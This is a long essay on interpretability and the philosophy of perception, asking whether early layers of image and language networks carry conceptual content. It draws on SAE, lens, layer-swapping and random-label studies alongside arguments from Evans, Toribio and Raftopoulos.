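A feature that responds to many different tokens seems more abstract than one that responds to a single token. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, counted token types in FlatASCEND, a small transformer trained on patients' records. Its tokens are coded events, such as a high result on a blood test or a dose of a sedative. They trained an SAE on each layer, with layer 0 as the input. On records from outpatients, they found:

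| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

One layer-6 feature, found in intensive-care records, responds most to benzodiazepines but also to opioids and propofol. Patients on ventilators often receive these drugs together for sedation. The feature seems to group drugs from three classes by the situation in which doctors give them, which is more abstract than the way the "follow" feature in GPT-2 groups forms of one word. However, the feature could also just reflect which tokens tend to occur together.

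A high count alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since features that respond to noise can also be active on many tokens, as Heap and colleagues found with their entropy measure. Context can also raise the count, because after the first layer each vector contains information about earlier events, so a feature for one event may stay active on unrelated tokens that follow it. In layer 6, 92.2 per cent of features drew most of their activation from one category, which is some evidence of coherence, but the categories are as broad as "medication". Sainsbury and colleagues treat individual features as illustrations because only 21 per cent reappeared when they retrained the SAEs with different random starting values.

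Comparing layer 0 with layer 6 also can't show whether the rise in between is steady, or what happens after layer 6. To study this, Sainsbury and colleagues look at how much of each layer's variance the SAEs explain with 16 active features per token. They describe a U-shaped curve with a low point at layer 6, where the representations are furthest from separate tokens. The outpatient figures fit this description, falling from 1.000 at layer 0 to 0.848 at layer 6, then rising to 0.860 at layer 9. But in the intensive-care data, the figure keeps falling after layer 6, from 0.895 to 0.884 at layer 9.

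The layer-6 features weren't especially useful for prediction either. Sainsbury and colleagues used the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict which patients would die, and measured how often the predictions gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The layer-6 features scored 0.836, worse than a simple count of the tokens in the record (0.864). The layer's full vectors scored 0.914, so the layer contained useful information that its supposedly conceptual features didn't capture.

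How researchers train the SAE also affects how many abstract features a layer seems to have. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a language model from Alibaba. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. By this test, 17.2 per cent of features were high-level in an ordinary SAE, which encodes one token at a time, compared with 34.8 per cent in an SAE trained on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Because the network and layer were the same, a difference of this size between two layers would mean little unless both were studied with the same kind of SAE.

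### The dimensions of a layer

Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways a set of vectors varies, and it can be computed without labels or features. Points along a curled wire in a room have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1.

One method, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. Suppose the points nearby are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour can lie anywhere in a ball of that radius, and the part of the ball within a distance of $r_2/m$ makes up a fraction $m^{-d}$ of its volume. Therefore

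$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>m\right)=m^{-d}, \qquad d\approx\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

where the second formula estimates $d$ from $N$ points. On a line, half of the ratios are above 2. In 20 dimensions, half are above only $2^{1/20}\approx1.035$, because in a high-dimensional space a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a generalisation of this method to five language models. Intrinsic dimension peaked in a phase before the later layers, and the representations in this phase were the first to transfer well to other language tasks. Models in which the phase started earlier tended to predict text better.

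The interpretation of the phase as one of abstraction depends on the transfer results, which show that the vectors have become useful for something besides identifying tokens. Intrinsic dimension alone isn't enough, because random noise also has a very high intrinsic dimension, and a layer could gain dimensions by keeping more surface detail.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that middle layers often did better than the last one. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that these support this advantage, since middle layers also resemble human brain activity more closely.

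The brain comparison is harder to interpret than the tasks. Researchers usually make it by fitting a linear map from a layer's vectors to brain scans, and vectors that vary in more ways may fit the scans better for that reason alone. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a related problem with model size. When one group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

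### From words to languages and back

If features became steadily more abstract with depth, a text and its translation should share more active features in each successive layer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features from a relative of the SAE. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. If an English paragraph activates 40 features and its French translation 50, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5.

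The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends. The middle-layer overlap is a much stronger form of invariance than recognising a word with or without a capital letter. The low overlap at the start is unsurprising because the two versions share few tokens. At the end, the model has to produce a word in a particular language, so features that distinguish the languages become useful again.

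A newer technique shows this return to words token by token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated which words a vector would, on average, make a model more likely to say at some later point. They changed the residual stream slightly at one layer and calculated the effect on the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. Averaging over positions and a thousand texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. They call the resulting tool the Jacobian lens:

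$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The "norm" step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave words such as "fruit" and "thinking" at intermediate layers, and "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the fragment the model had to write next, which is as concrete as anything in the input.

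Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. In roughly the first third, the lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it gives words that can persist over many positions and often appear neither in the text nor in the model's next output. After that, it mainly gives the next token.

The lens also picked up the English words "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers when the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". A weaker reading is that the representation belongs to no language, and the lens shows it under the word the model most often uses for it. That word would usually be English if the thousand texts were mostly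 in English.

The lens's failure to find content in the early layers is weaker evidence than the content it finds later on. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss content in the early layers. It replaces everything between a layer and the output with one average linear step, and this approximation gets cruder the more layers it skips. It also finds only representations linked to single tokens, so it could easily miss a feature for, say, a paragraph's sentence structure.

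### Deleting and swapping layers

Even a rise followed by a fall suggests that each layer has its own place in a sequence. Transformers fit this description only loosely because of the residual stream, which carries each layer's input past the layer (engineers call this a skip connection). If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are what two neighbouring layers compute, the usual order and the swapped order give

$$x+f_1(x)+f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x+f_2(x)+f_1\big(x+f_2(x)\big)$$

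If each layer adds only a small amount to the stream, $f_2$ computes nearly the same thing with or without the contribution of $f_1$, so the two results are almost equal. Deleting the first of the two layers leaves $x+f_2(x)$, which is also close to the output with both layers. Without skip connections, deleting the first layer would give the second a kind of input it never received in training.

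In 2016, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie showed that deleting one layer from an image network without skip connections ruined its classifications, whereas deleting most single layers from one with skip connections had little effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

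The middle layers tolerated this best, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Lad and colleagues propose four broad stages: detokenization, building up features, combining candidate predictions, and sharpening the final one. The boundaries between these stages can't be very strict if neighbouring layers can be swapped. The early layers, however, seem to do work that the rest of the network needs, although removing the first layer also leaves every later layer with unfamiliar vectors.

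Many next words are easy to guess, so accuracy at ordinary prediction can hide cases in which the order does matter. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. With the lens, they saw 21 reach the top of the ranking at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the intermediate results mattered. Later features can therefore depend on earlier ones without being more abstract, as 42 depends on 21 here.

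### Texture and shape in image networks

The best-known challenge to the hierarchy in image networks came from testing how they classify images. If the last layers detect whole objects, a classifier should rely on an object's overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while ResNet-50, a standard network, mostly classified them by texture and labelled the cat "elephant".

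For several years, researchers widely took this to show that such networks classify by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased towards Texture*. An artificial picture with conflicting cues forces a network to choose between them, and the choice may depend on how strongly each cue comes through. The team instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much worse the networks performed. The networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the contours within small regions.

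This only partly restores the textbook picture. A network that recognises a cat from the outlines of an ear and a paw uses more than texture, but it doesn't need a feature for the shape of a whole cat. Newer training methods and architectures changed how much the networks depended on local shape, so depth alone doesn't determine this dependence. Both experiments also measured only the networks' answers, so they can't show at which layer features shift from texture to shape, or whether they shift at all.

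### Words bound to their positions

Recombination, the third of the four criteria, may not follow the hierarchy either. Adding the directions for *red*, *square*, *blue* and *circle* can't show which colour belongs to which shape. One solution is to multiply before adding. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a colour's vector by each number in a shape's vector gives a small table (their tensor product, written ⊗), and adding the tables for the two objects gives

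$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{circle}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{red}\otimes\text{circle}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{square}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two scenes now have different representations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested whether language models represent sentences in roughly this way. Instead of colours and shapes, they used words ("fillers") and "roles", such as subject or third word from the left.

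Researchers took the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence in seven language models, at five depths: the first layer after the embedding, about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through, and the last layer. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time at all five depths. When they replaced the vector with an approximation built only from words multiplied by roles, the reconstruction was still perfect.

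So information about who helped whom is available at the full stop from almost the first layer. But researchers trained a separate network to read it out, so the result doesn't show that the language model uses the information there. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar. In an early layer, the information may be little more than a record of each word's position, much like a convolutional layer's record of where each edge is.

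McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the models combine words and roles or have a separate code for each pair. They withheld some pairs while fitting the approximation, then tested it on sentences containing those pairs. If the models have no systematic way of combining words with roles, the approximation can at best guess the order of the $n$ words in a sentence's withheld pairs, and it will be right $1/n!$ of the time. The approximation did substantially better than this for vectors from the middle layer. This result is close to what Evans's Generality Constraint requires, except that it concerns how the model encodes a sentence and not what the model can think.

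To test whether models use this structure, they edited one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, while it worked on tasks such as arithmetic and rewriting sentences. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the representation of "polite" as describing the tourists and added the representation of "polite" as describing the economists. The model then usually answered as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses such structure somewhere, but it doesn't show at what depth, because the edits changed all the affected vectors in every layer at once.

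### Conclusions that follow a changed premise

Evidence that features play a role in inference appears at more specific depths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The prompt still mentioned webs, which should favour 8, so the model wasn't just following associations with the words in the prompt.

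On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. This timing makes it less likely that the swaps work because the "spider" direction already contains a bit of "8".

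A model can also use a single representation to reach several conclusions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents changed each answer accordingly. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Such a representation is closer to a premise than anything researchers have shown in early layers. It still falls short of Brandom's standard for a person who reports that something is red, because that person must also know what would count against the report.

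Even in the middle layers, only part of what the model represents works like this. The components that the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently used some other representation of the language for that task. Many of the middle-layer features that the lens doesn't pick out concern syntax and similar low-level matters.

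The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the effect in a band of intermediate layers, but their commentary discusses Anthropic's results and doesn't replicate them. The most useful check on the location comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

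$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

They then measured the resulting vector's position at each layer on a scale from 0 (what country B alone would produce) to 1 (what country A alone would produce). In early layers, this position was roughly proportional to the share of A in the mixture, so a mixture with 30 per cent of A would lie near 0.3. From about layer 38 onwards, the vector was nearly always close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as $\alpha$ increased.

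This is the clearest sign that the response changes in kind partway through a model, from graded to something more like a decision between categories. But real text never contains a token that is 30 per cent France and 70 per cent China. For an ordinary country name, the token ID already identifies the word before the first layer, so no such decision is needed in the early layers.

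## Whether later layers and training goals shape early features

Nobody has found representations like "spider", which a model uses somewhat like a premise, in the first layers of a network. Early features might still be conceptual because of what they are for. An argument from usefulness would go like this:

1. Training keeps only those early features that help later layers with the network's task.
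2. Later layers perform the task by classifying inputs under concepts, such as "dog".
3. So concepts organise the early features.

The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 make this look plausible, since detecting where objects end is useful to a network that has to name them.

The premise about later layers is easy to accept in a weak sense. People chose ImageNet's classes using their own concepts, so a network that labels the images correctly separates dogs from cats roughly as people do. It may do so with what Boge calls a proxy for the concept, but that is compatible with the argument. The premise about training and the step to the conclusion are more doubtful.

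### How a goal reaches the first weights

Suppose a network has one input and two weights, with $w_1$ as its first layer and $w_2$ as its second:

$$y=w_2w_1x$$

If the correct output is $t$, we can measure the error by $L=\tfrac12(y-t)^2$. The gradient of each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(y-t)\,w_2\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=(y-t)\,w_1\,x$$

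Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Let $x=1$, $t=3$, $w_1=0.5$ and the step size be 0.1. If $w_2=2$, the output is 1 and the gradient for $w_1$ is −4, so $w_1$ rises to 0.9. If $w_2=-2$, the output is −1 and the gradient is 8, so $w_1$ falls to −0.3. With the same input and correct output, changing the sign of the later weight reverses the direction in which the earlier one changes.

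Backpropagation computes a deep network's gradients by starting at the output and working backwards, so the gradient for a first-layer weight depends on the weights in all later layers. In *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis derives the same dependence for two layers of many weights each. The training goal therefore influences the first layer through the later layers.

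But the gradient for $w_1$ also contains $x$. When a unit has many inputs, each training example changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the input the unit received. The training goal and the later layers determine only the multiple. With plain gradient descent, a first-layer filter is therefore its random starting weights plus a weighted sum of patches from the training images. The labels can change how much each patch counts, but they can't add anything that isn't in the patches.

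Timing is another difficulty for the argument. Theodosis describes an experiment by Maithra Raghu and colleagues in which earlier layers generally reached their final state sooner than later ones. If most later layers are still changing when the first filters take shape, finished detectors for ears or dogs can't have guided those filters. (The two layers closest to the output also settled early, so some information about the classes could have reached the first layer in time.)

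### What flows back during a run

In a feedforward network, activations only move forward, so after training the first layer receives nothing from later layers. Deleting all the later layers would not change the number an edge filter produces for a given image patch.

Text generation complicates this, because a language model adds each token it produces to the text and then processes the longer text. If Claude answers "8" to the riddle about the animal that spins webs, the embedding of "8" enters the first layer as it would if a person had typed it, without the "spider" representation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits. Attention provides no other route from later layers to earlier ones, since a layer's attention block reads only the vectors that enter that same layer at other positions.

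Later layers can influence early vectors more in diffusion language models than in models that write from left to right. Diffusion models refine a whole sequence over several steps (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*), so the tokens a model fills in at one step can change the early vectors at many positions in the next. The later layers still influence the early ones only through the choice of tokens.

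### Changing the task

If the concepts in later layers organised the early features, networks trained for different tasks should have different early features. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, kept them fixed, and trained new later layers to classify images from the other group. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from a network trained on the same group as the new layers.

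Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Transferring layers 4 to 7 lowered accuracy more clearly, partly because their features were specific to the old classes. In the control, freezing layers 4 or 5 also lowered accuracy, apparently because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that new later layers couldn't relearn. In layers 6 and 7, specificity to the old classes accounted for most of the loss. When one group contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones, the loss at the deepest layers was 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the random groups.

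The same two early layers worked equally well for both groups of 500 classes, so it would be odd to say that the first group's concepts organised them. However, each randomly chosen group contained about half of ImageNet's kinds of cat, and both tasks involved naming objects. A defender of the argument could say that something more general, such as the concept of an object, organised the early layers in both networks.

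Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, went further and removed the labels and nearly all of the pictures. They made more than a million variants of one photograph by cropping, rescaling, rotating and recolouring it. They then trained AlexNet on these by self-supervision, which means that the training targets come from the pictures themselves. One of their three methods, DeepCluster, alternates between grouping pictures by their activations and training the network to predict the groups. To compare the results, they trained linear probes on each convolutional layer to identify ImageNet's classes. The probes' accuracy, in per cent, was:

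| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million pictures, with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| 1.28 million pictures, DeepCluster | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| One photograph, DeepCluster | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

First-layer features trained on one unlabelled photograph did slightly better than those trained on 1.28 million labelled pictures. Asano and colleagues make this claim about the "first few layers", but that overstates the result, because the network trained with labels is already almost five points ahead in layer 2.

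They also froze the first two layers learned from the photograph and trained the rest of the network with labels. This network reached 52.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.4 per cent for a network trained with labels throughout and 42.6 per cent when the first two layers were random. Freezing alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 52.5 and 59.4, because Yosinski and colleagues lost no accuracy when they froze two layers trained on the same classes. Training with labels, or on a wider range of pictures, therefore seems to improve the first two layers.

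Training on one photograph still involves human choices. By rescaling and recolouring the photograph, the researchers decided which differences the network should learn to ignore. In a separate test on small pictures, rescaling alone raised accuracy by at least ten points in every layer. Training can therefore encourage a form of invariance without using any class such as "dog".

### Labels without meaning

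A harsher test is to train on random labels, which *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed image networks can learn perfectly. Each class is then an arbitrary list of pictures, so the later layers have no concept to classify them by.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, compared first layers trained with true and random labels. They took the principal directions $u_i$ of the training patches, such as the sum and difference of two neighbouring pixels, and measured how strongly the layer's $K$ filters respond to each direction on average:

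$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{\mathsf T}u_i)^2$$

A layer's energy profile is the list of all its $e_i$. For VGG11, a convolutional network, the profiles after training on true labels and on random labels had a correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), 0.91 on a version with 100 classes, and 0.96 on photographs of faces. The profiles after training on random labels had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the profiles before training. Training therefore changed the filters a great deal, and in much the same way with true or random labels.

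The profile leaves out how each filter combines the directions. Two layers could have the same profile even if only one contained clear edge filters, so these correlations don't show that the individual filters were the same.

Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest. On CIFAR10, deep networks trained this way performed almost as well as those with every layer trained. They did so without the characteristic profile that training produces, which counts against the premise that training keeps only useful features.

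Yosinski and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet, where random filters in the first layer clearly lowered accuracy. Filter size may explain some of the difference. VGG11 applies 64 filters to patches of three by three pixels in three colours, more than enough to preserve all 27 numbers before ReLU. AlexNet, whose design Yosinski and colleagues followed, has 96 filters for patches of 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 numbers. Its filters, if random, can't preserve a whole patch, so later layers have to recover the rest from overlapping patches.

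### Why the first layer ignores most labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels aligns the principal directions of the first-layer weights with those of the data. Their proof relies on symmetry. For example, swapping two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9 reverses the sign of their difference and leaves their sum unchanged. If the pixel values are normally distributed, the swap doesn't alter the statistics of the data. If the labels are also random and the starting weights favour no direction, training is equally likely to produce a filter or its mirror image. Across many trained filters, the components along the sum and the difference are then uncorrelated, so the filters have the same principal directions as the pixels.

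The proof assumes normally distributed data, but Maennel and colleagues observed roughly the same alignment in networks trained on photographs, even with real labels. They suggest this is because a small patch contains almost no information about the label. For example, nine pixels of a dog's back can look much like nine pixels of a truck.

Chowers and Weiss went on to derive how sensitive the filters become to each direction. Leaving out constants and a small term for the starting weights, their formula is

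$$e_i\propto\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of the patches along direction $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $t$ is the number of training steps. The labels don't appear in it. Early in training, $e_i$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i$, but after many steps it approaches $1/\lambda_i$.

For the two pixels, the sum has variance 1.9 and the difference has variance 0.1, so the two values of $\lambda$ differ by a factor of $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$. The filters start out 4.4 times more sensitive to the sum, which measures brightness, and would end up 4.4 times more sensitive to the difference, which marks an edge. This would happen with any labels unrelated to either direction.

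The derivation assumes a linear network with one hidden layer and treats the patches of a picture as uncorrelated, which isn't true of photographs. Even so, the formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks was between 0.9 and 0.96, though Chowers and Weiss chose $t$ to get the best fit.

They also found a case in which the goal does shape the first layer. They sorted the CIFAR10 pictures into ten new classes by how strongly their patches varied along one principal direction. The correlation between the profiles from training with these labels and with random labels fell to around 0. By contrast, goals such as naming dogs and trucks have almost no effect on first layers, because these goals have so little to do with the statistics of small patches.

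### Beyond the first layer

Labels matter more in deeper layers. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the inner layers of networks trained with true labels have weight matrices of low rank, meaning they use few independent directions, while random labels lead to a much higher rank. Neighbouring layers also become aligned with each other in both cases, but the alignment lasts only with true labels.

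Maennel and colleagues found that networks trained with random labels often learned a second task faster, partly because of the alignment in the early layers. Sometimes they learned it more slowly, because units in the later layers had specialised so much that few of them were active on new pictures.

*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026), which builds on the alignment result, reports that pretrained models reached 93.9 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR10 with entirely random labels, compared with 34.2 per cent for models trained from scratch. This measures how easily a whole model learns arbitrary labels, so it is only indirect evidence about the first layer.

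Self-supervised models can also separate categories that nobody labelled for them. Nalagatla and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, looking for single coordinates whose sign indicated a category fairly well. They found at least one for nine of twelve categories in DINOv2 and for eleven in the model trained on labels. The number of coordinates per category differed more. For primates, they found 30 in DINOv2 and 107 in the other model. They conclude that classification sharpens an existing organisation rather than creating it. The result doesn't concern early layers in particular, and differences in the training pictures could explain some of it.

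### Two ways to train a language model

In language models, the training goal can change the early layers much more. Most models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Diffusion language models learn to restore tokens hidden throughout a text.

Goel and colleagues compared the vectors of successive layers in three models of similar size. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, the vectors from layers 1 to 13 were nearly alike, with cosine similarities above 0.95. Qwen2.5, which was trained to predict the next token, had no such run of similar layers. Dream-7B began as Qwen2.5 and then received diffusion training, but its pattern still resembled Qwen2.5's. Early layers can therefore reflect a model's original training goal even after further training with a different one.

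Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers comes from a single coordinate, which is extremely large at every position through the first half of the model. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of $100/101\approx0.99$, but without the shared first coordinate it is 0. When the researchers left out LLaDA's large coordinate, the similarity fell, although the layers remained more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B, a next-token model with almost the same architecture. Removing the coordinate also reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 83 per cent to 0, whereas removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered Llama's accuracy by only four points.

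To isolate the effect of the training objective, Conzelmann and colleagues also trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the objective. They conclude that the diffusion objective causes the differences between the layers.

The training goal seems to affect image models too. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues report that most vision transformers get steadily better at classification towards their last layers. But one trained to predict image patches in sequence did best at its middle layers, like many language models.

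These results weaken the claim that early layers depend only on the data, but they give little support to the argument from usefulness. Concepts such as "dog" and "river" are presumably as useful for restoring a hidden word as for predicting the next one. Since the two goals require mostly the same concepts, a difference in early layers is hard to attribute to those concepts.

### Can beliefs change early vision?

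A similar dispute exists about human vision. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that early vision is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs, goals and emotions can't directly affect it. Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, defines this more precisely. If two people see and attend to the same thing under the same conditions, differences in what they believe, want or feel can't make their early visual states differ in content.

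Shifting attention to a different input doesn't count as shaping early processing. If you believe that it's time to turn the oven off, you may look at the kitchen clock, but the belief determines only where you look. Similarly, a token that a language model generates changes what its early layers receive, but not how they process it.

The philosopher Athanassios Raftopoulos holds that an early visual state has purely nonconceptual content if and only if it is impenetrable. On his account, concepts could get into early vision only by being built in or by acting on it from later stages. Impenetrability rules out the influence of later stages, and he argues that early vision has no built-in concepts either.

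Toribio grants for the sake of argument that early vision is impenetrable, but denies that this settles what kind of content it has. She thinks Raftopoulos confuses what a state requires with what causes it. An experience might give a perceiver a reason for a belief only if they have a certain concept, even if having that concept never changes the processing. The state would then be conceptual even though it is impenetrable.

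Her example in the other direction is the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone's concept of a rabbit may lead them to see the rabbit, but a person without the concept could see the same arrangement of parts, so the concept affects the experience without being necessary for it. Raftopoulos replies that the concept works through attention and so doesn't penetrate early vision. Toribio answers that his definition of "direct" is so narrow that any influence of concepts on perception counts as indirect.

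She also describes a view, taken from David Chalmers, that early visual states could have the same kind of content as beliefs even if they were impenetrable and the perceiver lacked the relevant concepts.

Feedforward networks give a further reason to doubt that impenetrability and nonconceptual content coincide. Within a single run, later layers can't alter earlier ones, so every layer, even the second-to-last, is impenetrable to those after it. If impenetrability were sufficient for nonconceptual content, Claude's "spider" representation would be nonconceptual for that reason alone. But its role in working out the number of legs is surely more relevant to whether it is conceptual. Raftopoulos could reply that the middle layers already belong to the network's equivalent of cognition, but then something other than impenetrability has to determine where cognition begins.

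His other possibility, that concepts are there from the start, matters more for networks. Training could build concepts into the first-layer weights, so that they would be present at the start of every run. The forward flow of activations doesn't rule this out. The random-label experiments are better evidence against it, at least for the first layers of image classifiers. Toribio's point about reasons is harder to apply because she is discussing visual states that a person is aware of.

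### From useful to conceptual

Even if training kept only useful features, those features might not be conceptual. A camera manufacturer might keep only the lens designs that let people recognise faces in the pictures. The concept of a face would then help explain the shape of the lens, but the lens would still only bend light. Likewise, a filter that only evens out brightness could help a network classify dogs.

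According to Toribio, Evans held that a visual state counts as an experience only if it "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying, and reasoning system". But he thought the content of such experiences was nonconceptual. On his view, then, providing input to a system that uses concepts is part of what makes a state an experience with nonconceptual content. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion of the argument from usefulness.

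A feature's usefulness may still help determine what it represents. If InceptionV1's boundary detectors combine their cues because later layers need to separate objects, that is another reason to think they represent "an object ends here". One could test this by retraining the network on random labels and checking whether any unit still combines these cues. If none did, the goal of naming objects would be a good explanation for why the detectors combine them. That would strengthen the case that the detectors represent the edges of objects, but it alone wouldn't make them conceptual.

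## Whether a sharp line can be drawn

A pixel value and the "spider" representation in Claude's middle layers are clearly different. The pixel value represents the brightness of one spot, whereas replacing the "spider" representation with "ant" changes the model's answer about the number of legs. But there may not be a particular place between them where input ends and concepts begin. A line could be blurred, like the one between hills and mountains, or exact but unimportant, like the one between surnames that start with A to M and the rest. We therefore have to ask how precise any proposed line is and whether it marks an important difference.

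### Does every layer do the same thing?

The continuity argument is meant to rule out all such lines at once:

1. Every layer applies the same kind of operation, namely weighted sums followed by a simple function such as ReLU.
2. Layers that apply the same kind of operation produce features of the same kind.
3. So no layer's features differ in kind from another's.

This argument doesn't establish whether the features are all conceptual or all non-conceptual. Which conclusion a reader draws from it depends on whether they are already sure that late features are conceptual or that edge filters aren't.

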